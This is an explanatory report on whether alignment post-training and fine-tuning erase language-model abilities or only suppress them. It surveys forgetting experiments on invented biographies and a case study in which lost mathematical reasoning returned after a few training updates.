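# Lost versus suppressed capability in aligned language models

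## What alignment training changes, and what it means to lose or suppress an ability

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. It trains the model to follow instructions, please human raters and refuse harmful requests, and produces an aligned model, the kind people use in chatbots.

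Post-training usually makes a model better at what its developers want from it, but it can also make the model worse at something else. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes an open post-training recipe, reports that one trial run on an unfiltered set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness noticeably degraded the model's other abilities, most visibly coding. Such a drop is called a regression, and the performance that developers give up by aligning a model is called the alignment tax. We can't tell from a regression alone whether training removed the ability from the network or the network still has it but no longer shows it by default.

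### From base model to aligned model

A base model continues text, whether or not the continuation is a useful answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, replied in two sentences with the name and the dates of his two terms. Both models produced the fact, but only Tülu 3 produced something a user would call an answer.

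The first step towards that behavior is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, with the same objective as in pretraining. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, summarizes SFT as teaching form. SFT works less well for qualities such as politeness, tone and safety because these are hard to specify as a single correct response, as a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

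Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by asking people to compare answers instead of writing them. Developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The language model then generates answers to many prompts, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, writes the aim as maximizing the average, over prompts x and answers y, of

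r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y for prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a fixed reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average is over the training prompts, so the penalty restrains the model only on the kind of text those prompts elicit, and an ability they never exercise can change without increasing the penalty.

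Two variants are common. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same aim but doesn't use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned reward model with a program, such as a unit test for code or an exact-match check for a sum.

Safety training uses the same methods on different data. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes the common procedure for models that reason at length before they answer. Developers first run SFT on examples of safe reasoning and safe answers, then apply reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on whether the final answer breaks the safety rules.

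Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, on which the base model already holds most of an aligned model's ability and post-training draws it out. As an example, Lambert cites the Allen Institute for AI's small model OLMoE Instruct, whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions that shared most of their pretraining. If post-training can draw out an ability, it might also suppress one. But Lambert expects the view to hold only when post-training is light, and developers are doing more of it. Reinforcement learning for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and leading developers have since spent a growing share of their computing on this stage. As post-training grows, it becomes less safe to assume that it only draws out or suppresses abilities the base model already had.

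### One score, two explanations

The standard way to measure a regression is to run the same benchmarks before and after alignment and subtract the scores. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the difference between the two average scores and calls that difference "catastrophic forgetting". This measurement doesn't establish forgetting, since scores can drop even when the model has forgotten nothing.

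Suppose a test asks for the chemical symbols of 100 elements. The base model gets 90 right, and after post-training the aligned model gets 60. Two different changes could produce that same score of 60. Training on chat data may have overwritten the weights that tied some element names to their symbols, so that the model now answers "Tu" for tungsten and would have to learn "W" again. Alternatively, raters may have preferred cautious replies to anything about chemistry, so that the model now often advises the user to look the symbol up, which the grader also marks wrong.

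The first version describes a lost capability, which the model would have to relearn before it could show it. The second describes a suppressed capability, which the model still has but does not show by default. In this example, a person reading the answers would soon notice the cautious replies. But suppression can also produce fluent wrong answers, which look the same as those of a model that lacks the ability.

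Philosophers have described a more general version of this problem, in which the same behavior fits more than one rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behavior fits both the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils do. Budding uses the term "tacit knowledge" only when a structure inside the network causes the behavior. In these terms, an ability is suppressed when its internal structure survives but is blocked from affecting the output, which behavior on a single test cannot establish.

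*The Master Key Hypothesis* (Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a capability as present when the model's average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline even after minor rewording. It calls a capability "latent" if steering or prompting can bring it out and "absent" if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Under this definition, whether a capability is present depends on the chosen prompts. A model that names the symbols only when the prompt begins with a page of a chemistry textbook has the ability under some sets of prompts but not others.

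Other definitions are based on the network's internal activity. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) is about models that learn one task after another, not alignment training. Wang calls forgetting "true" when the network's average internal activity on the old task has moved by more than a set distance, and "spurious" when the activity has stayed close and only its connection to the first output token has broken. Wang expects a little training, often on 50 to 100 examples, to reverse spurious forgetting, and true forgetting to require extensive retraining.

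However, how far a model's internal activity moves does not always match how hard an ability is to recover. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments on invented facts that new training can shift the internal activity for all the old facts a long way in one common direction while leaving the facts' positions relative to one another almost unchanged. The facts are still recoverable after this shift. This report therefore defines loss and suppression by what it takes to get the ability back.

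### Mixed and partial cases

Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats destroyed and suppressed capabilities as "fundamentally distinct". It attributes destruction mainly to successive rounds of SFT and suppression mainly to preference training. However, Palit and colleagues observed both processes in a single run. The model reversibly lost access to old facts, while individual facts slowly eroded and training on new material did not restore them. In the chemistry example, the 30 missing points might consist of 20 cautious replies and 10 lost symbols.

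Each process can also be partial, and the way a model chooses a token explains how. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The program that runs the model then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

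Suppose a base model is asked for the chemical symbol for potassium. It gives "K" a logit of 8 and "I", the start of "I'd suggest checking a reference", a logit of 6. If no other token is a serious candidate, "K" has a probability of about 88 percent. Post-training then raises the logit of "I" to 9 and leaves "K" unchanged, which lowers the probability of "K" to about 27 percent. The model now usually gives the cautious reply, although "K" still has a higher logit than any other symbol. The ability is only partly suppressed, because about one in four samples is still correct. If training had instead lowered the logit of "K" to the level of wrong symbols such as "P" and "Po", the model could only guess once the cautious reply was blocked. In an intermediate case, "K" might keep a slight lead over the other symbols, smaller than before.

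Small changes in probability can therefore produce large changes in score, and the ratio between them varies by task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured both after a round of DPO. A task labeled "router" lost 30 points, while one involving JSON lost about 3.5, yet the log probability of the correct answer fell only about 1.4 times as far on the router task. The paper's preferred explanation, which it does not present as proven, is that the training favored wordy answers and the router task required the format least like them. Whatever the cause, the size of a drop in score is a poor guide to how much the underlying probabilities have changed.

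### Recovery tests

To find out whether an ability has survived, researchers try to bring it back without teaching it anew. Such attempts are recovery tests, and they belong to the wider business of elicitation, the effort spent on getting a model's best performance. There are four main kinds, in order of how far they intervene:

1. The tester changes the prompt or the sampling rule. This may mean rewording the question, adding a few solved examples or drawing many answers instead of one; the weights stay as they are.
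2. The tester reads or changes the model's internal activity. Reading means inspecting logits or training a probe, and changing means steering the model while it runs.
3. The tester applies light fine-tuning: further training on few examples or for few updates, too little to teach the skill from nothing.
4. The tester trains the model on the skill again in full, and compares how much training it needs with what a model that never had the skill needs.

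A probe is a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. In the chemistry example, a researcher would record the activity while the model processes each element's name and train the probe to predict the symbol. If the probe does well on elements left out of its own training, the activity carries information about the symbols, even when the model's answers do not. This does not show that the model uses that information, so a probe alone does not meet Budding's demand for a causal structure.

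Steering provides more direct evidence because researchers alter a model's internal activity and observe the effect. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the same questions through two versions of a model, one that showed an ability and one that barely did, and averaged the differences in internal activity. They then added the resulting direction to another model's activity at every layer as it generated text. Adding a mathematical reasoning direction from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised a 14-billion-parameter base model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 61.1 to 71.3 percent, without changing its weights. The post-trained version of the larger model scored 67.8 percent.

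Light fine-tuning often relies on a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W, so the network multiplies by W + BA instead of W. Roitman puts the usual size of an adapter at under 1 percent of the model's parameters; in one of the textbook's exercises, on a 3-billion-parameter model, it comes to about 8 million. Detaching the adapter restores the original model exactly. With the adapter attached, the combined model can act as if it had forgotten old skills, even though the original weights are intact.

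When a test for a suppressed skill involves training, the training itself might have taught the skill. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model with one that never learned the skill. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) made this comparison with robot control models. The researchers suppressed a skill by subtracting from the weights the change that learning it had produced, then trained on the skill again. After 250 steps, the altered model succeeded in 85 percent of 20 trials, while a model that had never practiced the skill succeeded in none. The difference shrinks with more training, because a capable model can learn one such skill within a few hundred steps. A recovery is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many steps and examples it took.

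### Why the evidence comes from open models

Outsiders can send prompts to a closed model and read its replies, but they need the weights to use probes, steering or their own adapters. Most comparisons also require the base model that the aligned model was trained from. Leading developers rarely release either. Their methods are also hard to reconstruct. Lambert describes open groups as struggling to reproduce, or even learn of, basic techniques used at closed laboratories.

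Outsiders studying a closed model can only change its prompt, which limits what they can learn. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used a changed prompt on OpenAI's closed GPT models to separate "suppressed latent ability" from "lost capability". The paper makes a claim about the models' behavior but not about what training did to them, because nobody can test that without access to the laboratory. Researchers therefore turn to families such as Llama and Qwen, which are available in both base and post-trained versions. These models are often smaller than the leading closed ones, and many received lighter post-training, the condition under which Lambert expects abilities to survive in suppressed form. Results from them may therefore make suppression look more common than it is in the most heavily trained systems.

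## Facts that vanish and return: fine-tuning on invented biographies

Nobody has a full list of the facts that an ordinary language model learned in pretraining. When the model stops giving an answer, researchers often can't tell whether it ever learned the fact. If the answer comes back after more training, they can't tell whether the new data supplied it. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a randomly generated name, a birthplace, a university, an employer and other details. They then know which facts the model was trained on, and when.

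The models in these experiments learn one set of facts and then another. This is not alignment training, since it involves no human raters or rules about refusal, but the experiments are relevant because they allow an unusually clean test of whether a missing fact is still in the network.

### Forgetting within 150 updates

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people. One of them, Curtis Chase Emley, came from Elk Grove, California, studied at Kansas State University and worked for HP. Each person had six such attributes and five short biographies that stated them in different words. In Task 0, the model then learned to answer questions about people from these biographies, such as which university Emley attended. Task 1 used the same kinds of question about 20,000 new people,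 so the model also had to learn new facts.

Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within the first 150 of Task 1's 62,500 updates. At 48 questions per update, the model had seen only 7,200 questions about the new people by then. The researchers doubted that so little training could have erased hundreds of thousands of facts. They had already seen a similar reversal in a safety-trained chat model.

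To find out, they took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 updates of Task 1 scored nearly 100 percent, and the copy from the end scored 96 percent.

The fine-tuning was substantial, since half of Task 0 came to at least 150,000 questions (the paper gives the number of people in Task 0 as 100,000 in one place and 50,000 in another). The test is convincing because the model never saw the test questions during the retraining. The researchers had drawn each person's university, birthplace and major independently, so relearning that Emley went to Kansas State gives no clue to where anyone else studied. If the model had lost the held-out facts, retraining on the other half could have taught it how to answer, but it would still have had to guess among 300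 universities or 200 birth cities.

The fall to 10 percent is in accuracy on the first token of each answer, while the recovered scores count only complete answers. Accuracy on complete answers was about 11 percent at the end of Task 1, so the change of measure does not explain the recovery to 96 percent.

Zheng and colleagues named this effect spurious forgetting. They define it formally for a model that learns task A and then trains on task B, after which its error on A rises sharply. The forgetting is spurious if training on a third dataset, which shares no facts with A or B, returns the error on A to its level before training on B. By that standard, almost all the forgetting in their experiment was spurious, though about 4 percent of the answers did not come back.

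Their explanation is that a score depends on both knowledge and "task alignment", their term for the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task. The term has nothing to do with human values. The first 150 updates of Task 1 changed the weights along nearly the same axes as Task 0 had, but in the opposite direction, so they undid what Task 0 had taught the model about answering. Keeping the lower layers fixed during Task 1 left accuracy on Task 0 at 44 percent instead of 11, and mixing in 20 percent of the old questions left it at 77 percent.

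The drop still happened at lower learning rates (smaller weight changes per update), but later, after about 1,000 updates at the lowest rate that worked. Starting a new task too fast therefore does not fully explain it. The drop also depended on how much the model had to learn, and the model forgot little when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people.

### A collapse that reverses itself

In that experiment, the old facts came back only after training on old questions. Palit and colleagues found a case where old facts partly came back without training on any old data.

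The researchers pretrained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each attribute, they split the possible answers in half and used one half for group A and the other for group B, so if Boston was on A's list of cities, nobody in B came from Boston. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

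Recall of group B hardly changed at first. Recall of group A collapsed to 12 percent after about 50 updates, partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new people, and then slowly declined. In a second version of the network, with the feedforward layers that most language models have, recall of A fell to 53 percent, recovered to 93 percent and then slowly declined to 75 percent. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

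At the low point, the first version still ranked the correct answer above every other answer in A's half for 86 percent of A's facts. It was answering with cities from B's list rather than confusing Boston with the other cities on A's list.

### How a common shift hides facts

Palit and colleagues reproduced the collapse and recovery in a much simpler network, an associative memory that links each question to an answer. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) had used a small network of this kind to reproduce forgetting after fine-tuning on new biographies. Palit's version also explains why the facts return.

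In the model, each fact i has a key, a vector that stands for the question:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

The vector μ is the same for every fact and represents what all the questions have in common, such as their wording. The vector e_i is random and belongs to one fact only. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys share. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, h_i = W₁k_i. It then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length (normalization) and multiplies it by a second matrix, W₂, to get a logit for each possible answer.

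Training on a new fact changes W₁, and this also moves the hidden states of old facts. For an old fact a, the movement is

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b

where the sum runs over the n new facts. The vector δ_b is the gradient of the error on new fact b, the direction in which a change to b's hidden state would increase the error fastest. The product k_b · k_a measures how much the two keys overlap. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the individual parts of the keys contribute little and the overlap is close to α for every pair. The equation then simplifies to

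dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of the new facts' gradients. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact a is, so all the old hidden states move together.

All the new answers lie in B's half, while the model at first spreads its guesses over both halves, so training on each new fact shifts its guesses towards B's half. The common shift δ̄ is therefore not close to zero, as it would be if the new facts needed changes in different directions. It raises the logits of B's answers for all the old questions at once. B's answers then outrank A's, which keep their order among themselves.

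Normalization later reverses the shift. Let s be the size of the common shift and σ the size of the part of a new fact's hidden state that belongs to that fact alone. To a first approximation,

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions. The shared margin γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favors a new fact's correct answer over what the model currently predicts, and the individual margin γ_ind measures the same for the fact's own part. The sign of the bracket decides whether the shift grows or shrinks:

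- At the start, γ_sh is positive, because moving towards B's half helps with every new fact. The shift begins to grow.
- The model is also confidently wrong about the new people, so γ_ind is negative and −sγ_ind is positive. The shift keeps growing even after γ_sh has dropped to about zero, which happens once the model's guesses are all in B's half.
- As the model learns the individual new people, γ_ind turns positive. The same term now shrinks the shift.

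The shift reverses because a normalized hidden state has a fixed length, so a large shared part leaves little room for the individual part. This does no harm while the individual part points to a wrong answer. Once it points to the right one, the model can improve on the new facts by reducing the shared part, which also improves its recall of the old facts because they have the same shared part. Without normalization, the equation becomes ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term that could reverse the shift, and in simulations the old facts never returned.

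The model also accounts for the delay. The component shared by the new facts enters every hidden state with weight α, while the error on a single fact enters that fact's state with weight 1/n. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the shared component had 64 times the weight.

Erosion comes from small overlaps between individual keys, which the approximation ignores. These overlaps differ from pair to pair, so they shift each old hidden state differently, and no term in the equations reverses the shift. When the simple network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer from the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer from a random new fact.

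Preventing the reversible collapse did not prevent the lasting erosion. When the researchers blocked changes along the shared direction throughout training, the collapse never happened. Yet after 5,000 updates the network recalled 45 percent of the old facts, compared with 51 percent without the block.

### Removing the shift

If a common shift causes the collapse, subtracting it should restore recall. In the small transformers, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in logits over all of A's facts about the same attribute and subtracted that average. In the version with feedforward layers, this raised recall at the low point from 53 to 99 percent and left only the slow erosion.

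They then tried OLMo 2 1B, an open language model pretrained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 real facts, such as company headquarters and citizenship, and fine-tuned the model on new facts in two runs. One used invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. The other used real products whose manufacturers the model had not learned.

Real prompts vary too much for a simple average, so the researchers edited the weights instead. The change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix can be split into components that each respond to one input direction and write to one output direction. The researchers removed the largest component of the change to each of 112 matrices. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87 percent of the old facts.

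| New facts | Updates | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size changed nothing. But the edit might simply have undone some of the training, since it moves the weights part of the way back to the original model and lowers recall of the new facts. To check this, the researchers compared the edited and unedited models at the point where both recalled the same share of new facts. With real products, when that share was 34 percent, the edited model recalled 88 percent of the old facts and the unedited model 73 percent, a difference that undoing some of the training would not have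 produced.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a related result for five Llama models in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. Up to 90 percent of the weight changes from fine-tuning did not improve the models' knowledge, and reversing them could raise scores on factual questions, depending on the fine-tuning data.

In OLMo, the old facts began to return without help only when the new facts were about invented people. With real products, the old facts kept declining even after the model had learned every new one. Palit and colleagues attribute this to whether a subject's name hints at the answer, as a car's name suggests its maker but an invented person's name gives no clue to their employer. The shared direction therefore stays useful for the real products, and training never removes it. This explanation is less certain than the effect of the edit, because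 the two sets of facts differ in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

### From biographies to alignment training

It is unclear how much the common shift explains, even in the biography experiments. Zheng and colleagues drew the new people's answers from the same lists as the old people's. In Palit's transformers, new answers spread over the whole range caused only a slow decline, but Zheng's model collapsed. Palit and colleagues suggest only that their shift may be one form of the lost task alignment Zheng's group described.

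Alignment data also differ from biographies in how many new facts they contain, which seems to matter a lot. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on real facts from Wikipedia. When half of the training questions concerned facts the model did not know, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell about 15 points from its peak, but accuracy held steady when all the questions concerned known facts. Training that mainly teaches a model how to respond should therefore damage its factual recall less.

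A test on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, is closer to real post-training. After SFT on 15,000 of these examples, a small Qwen model's accuracy on facts related to the data ended 7.4 points below its peak and 2.6 points below its starting level. Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether the missing facts could be recovered, and they acknowledge that some of the loss may be a failure of recall.

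They also cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points by penalizing the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned the new facts. The penalty in RLHF works on the same principle, so RLHF may disturb stored facts less than plain SFT does, at least for questions similar to its training prompts.

Some facts may be lost whatever the method. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's limited capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting, even when training includes old data. In Kaplan's experiments, however, forgetting depended more on how closely the new names resembled the old ones than on capacity. Teaching a model a million made-up places with realistic names lowered its score on real places by up to 39 points, while teaching it a million places with random codes for names lowered the score by at most 4.

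Larger models also seem to lose access to facts after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions. Its score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test with free-form answers, fell from 65 to 44 percent, while its scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge held steady. The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the training but not after. For 77 percent of them, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. With four solved examples in the prompt, the model again answered 90 percent of the 300 correctly. Much of the drop therefore came from a change in how the model answers, which a strict grader marks as an error, though some of the answers were simply wrong.

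No one has tested whether alignment training produces a common shift like Palit's. It plausibly meets the conditions, since all transformers have normalization layers, chat prompts share a format, and the answers that raters prefer share a style. If it does produce such a shift, the result for real products is probably the better guide to what would happen next. A helpful tone or a cautious opening keeps earning reward throughout RLHF, so there would be no training pressure to reverse a shift that produces it.

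## Mathematical reasoning restored by five training updates

Solving a competition mathematics problem can take thousands of tokens, whereas recalling a fact takes only a few. A model may score poorly because it skips the working, stops too soon or reasons badly. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, studied a model whose mathematical reasoning collapsed after ordinary instruction tuning. Before collecting the data, Sheikh registered a rule for when the collapse would count as a lost ability. The first test result met that rule, but the next experiment reversed the conclusion that the ability was lost.

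### Three ways to practice one skill

Reasoning models write their working in a marked reasoning block before they answer. Developers can train this habit with few examples. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 worked solutions, which its model saw five times each. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) found that 128 passes over 400 solutions beat a single pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 points on hard mathematics and science tests. That paper tested its models as soon as this training ended, whereas Sheikh asked how much of the reasoning survives further training.

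The experiment started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved 94.7 percent of the 221 test problems when it reasoned first. Sheikh trained LoRA adapters on the base model's own correct solutions to other problems, so the training taught no new mathematics. Three models received 140 updates of 32 examples each:

- The drilled model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 solutions to as many problems, once each.
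- The fresh-solution model went through the drilled model's 579 problems just as often, but with a different correct solution each time.

When they reasoned first, all three models solved about 95 percent of the test problems, so the trained models did no better than the base model. The training had changed how often they reasoned. The base model opened a reasoning block on its own in 39 percent of its answers, while the drilled and once-trained models always did.

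### Free and forced accuracy

Sheikh scored each model in two ways. Free accuracy is the share of correct answers when the model responds without intervention. Forced accuracy is the share when the tester begins the response with the marker that opens the reasoning block and the model continues from there. The base model's free accuracy was 74.7 percent and its forced accuracy was 94.7 percent. This 20-point gap is already a mild case of suppression, since the model could solve those problems but often skipped the reasoning it needed.

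Other research also separates the ability to reason from the choice to use it. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered base models towards behaviors such as checking a result or backtracking, and used a trained reasoning model to decide when to induce each one. This closed about 76 percent of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent when it had been fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions. The lower figure suggests that such fine-tuning also teaches ways of reasoning that the base model lacks.

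A model can therefore score worse because it reasons less often. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned the reasoning model Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with an empty reasoning block before each answer. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the model then produced a complete, non-empty reasoning block in only 60 percent of its answers and got 80 percent right overall. It was right 98 percent of the time when it reasoned, which implies about 53 percent for the other answers. Part of that difference could be because the model skipped reasoning on harder questions. Forced accuracy avoids this problem because the tester opens the reasoning block on every question.

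### What the later training did

Sheikh then continued training each model's adapter on data that did not teach mathematics. The realistic version was one pass through 8,544 human-written instructions and answers from the No Robots dataset. Two stress tests used only 20 updates, at three times the learning rate. One used 640 of the same instructions, and the other used puzzles with bare answers, which reward a model for answering without reasoning. All of this was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, not safety training.

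The table gives forced accuracy before and after each kind of training.

| Model | Before | One pass of instructions | Stress test, instructions | Stress test, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

Only the drilled model collapsed. The fresh-solution model was trained on the same few problems, so the collapse came from repeating the same texts, not from the small number of problems.

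The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In the stress test on instructions, four sets of drilled solutions all led to larger drops than the once-trained model's, but the difference ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. Nothing Sheikh measured beforehand predicted which set would do worst.

In one further run, slightly more than a fifth of the 1,920 chat examples came from collections of safety and refusal data. After 60 updates at the normal learning rate, the drilled model had lost 10.3 points more than the once-trained one, compared with 13.1 points more after the same amount of training on No Robots. The safety examples therefore caused no obvious extra damage, but the run did not isolate their effect, so claims about safety training of reasoning models need separate evidence.

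After the stress test on instructions, none of the 9-billion-parameter models that Sheikh checked opened a reasoning block on its own, and their free accuracy fell to between 22 and 34 percent. The drilled and once-trained models were only 9.7 points apart on free accuracy but 35.4 points apart on forced accuracy, which is measured with the tester opening the block. An ordinary benchmark would have shown two large regressions of similar size, although the once-trained model had only stopped choosing to reason and the drilled model also failed when the block was opened for it.

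### The first verdict: lost

Opening the reasoning block does not make a model continue to the end. After the stress test on puzzles, 49 percent of the drilled model's forced responses stopped within 100 tokens, and only 8 of 884 closed the block. The once-trained model's median response was 1,294 tokens long. If the drilled model had merely learned to stop early, making it continue should have restored its accuracy.

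Sheikh used a method from Muennighoff and colleagues, who lengthened a model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise have stopped. Sheikh added "Wait" up to eight times whenever a response ended before 1,024 tokens or without a boxed final answer. This raised the drilled model's accuracy from 59.3 to 71.7 percent after the stress test on instructions, and from 22.5 to 26.1 percent after the one on puzzles.

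The drilled model lost more points than the once-trained model. Under the registered rule, the ability counted as lost if at least half of this extra drop remained when both models received the "Wait" treatment. After the instructions, the extra drop shrank from 36.2 to 21.3 points, a recovery of 41 percent. After the puzzles, it shrank from 73.1 to 68.3 points, a recovery of 6.5 percent. More than half remained in both cases, so the ability counted as lost.

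In a later revision, Sheikh also changed the sampling rule and blocked the tokens that end a turn until the model had closed its reasoning block. This recovered 43 percent of the drilled model's drop after the instructions. After the puzzles, it lowered accuracy slightly, for a recovery of −5 percent. Unable to end its turn, the model wrote until it hit the token limit in 97 percent of samples, and the median sample contained 180 boxed answers.

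The scorer counted only the last boxed answer, which penalized a model that boxed a correct answer and then kept writing. When Sheikh counted the first boxed answer in these samples instead, the recovery after the puzzles rose from −5 to 47 percent. Sheikh chose this scoring after seeing the samples, so it is weaker evidence than the registered result. But it shows that the measured recovery depended heavily on how the scorer treated rambling responses.

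### The second verdict: suppressed

Sheikh gave the broken models a little more reasoning training to find out whether they had to relearn the ability. The training used the base model's correct solutions to 640 problems that none of the models had trained on. Each update used 32 solutions, so five updates used 160.

The recovered share after k updates is

R_k = (a_k − a_0) / (a_ref − a_0)

Here a_0 is the broken model's forced accuracy before the new training, a_k is its forced accuracy after k updates, and a_ref is the once-trained model's accuracy after the same stress test. A share of 0 means no recovery, and a share of 1 means that the broken model has caught up with the once-trained one. After the stress test on instructions, the drilled model started at 59.3 percent and reached 93.9 percent in five updates, while the once-trained model stood at 94.7 percent:

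R_5 = (93.9 − 59.3) / (94.7 − 59.3) = 34.6 / 35.4 ≈ 0.98

By the same formula, "Wait" had recovered only 0.35, and a single update recovered 0.72. Sheikh had registered that an R_5 of at least 0.75 would mean the ability was suppressed.

The test also covered models trained on solutions by gpt-oss-120b, a stronger open model from OpenAI. Their reasoning had collapsed even further but recovered just as fast.

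| Drilled on | Stress test | Before | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 5 updates | R_5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions | Instructions | 59.3% | 84.7% | 90.3% | 93.9% | 0.98 |
| Own solutions | Puzzles | 22.5% | 51.0% | 79.5% | 92.8% | 0.97 |
| gpt-oss-120b's solutions | Instructions | 33.7% | 76.4% | 87.1% | 93.1% | 0.98 |
| gpt-oss-120b's solutions | Puzzles | 1.1% | 21.6% | 70.5% | 91.5% | 0.96 |

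To check whether the new training would improve any model's mathematics, broken or not, Sheikh gave the same training to the once-trained model, whose accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. This control provides only weak evidence, because that model already solved about 95 percent of the problems and had little room to improve.

A second control tested whether the model had relearned mathematics from the solutions. Sheikh trained the drilled model on the base model's reasoned responses to general chat prompts, such as coding requests and questions in many languages. Worked mathematical word problems made up only about 1 to 1.5 percent of the dataset the prompts came from. After 20 updates, forced accuracy reached 94.0 percent in the model broken by instructions and 92.3 percent in the one broken by puzzles, recovered shares of 0.98 and 0.97. The examples demonstrated complete reasoned responses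 but contained hardly any mathematics, so the mathematical ability must have survived in the model.

Sheikh had registered in advance that a share of at least 0.5 in this control would rule out any loss beyond the habit of reasoning, and so dropped the earlier verdict. The rule for "Wait" had assumed that a nudge would bring out a surviving ability. A few updates probably worked where the nudge failed because a nudge changes the text at only one point, and the same damaged weights then choose every token that follows. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that an ability is gone.

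### Why the drilled adapter broke

A small training step changes an adapter's matrix product, BA, by roughly

B·ΔA + ΔB·A

so the size of each matrix scales the effect of a step in the other. Drilling left B, which starts at zero, about twice as large as in the once-trained adapter. Later updates then moved the drilled model's weights about 1.6 times as far.

Sheikh tested whether large adapter matrices caused the fragility by merging the drilled adapter into the base weights and starting a new one. After one pass of instructions, the merged model scored 96.2 percent, compared with 86.0 percent when training continued on the old adapter. But the stress test on instructions lowered the merged model to 86.4 percent, while the once-trained model lost nothing in the same test. Large matrices therefore explain only part of the fragility, and Sheikh does not present them as a proven cause.

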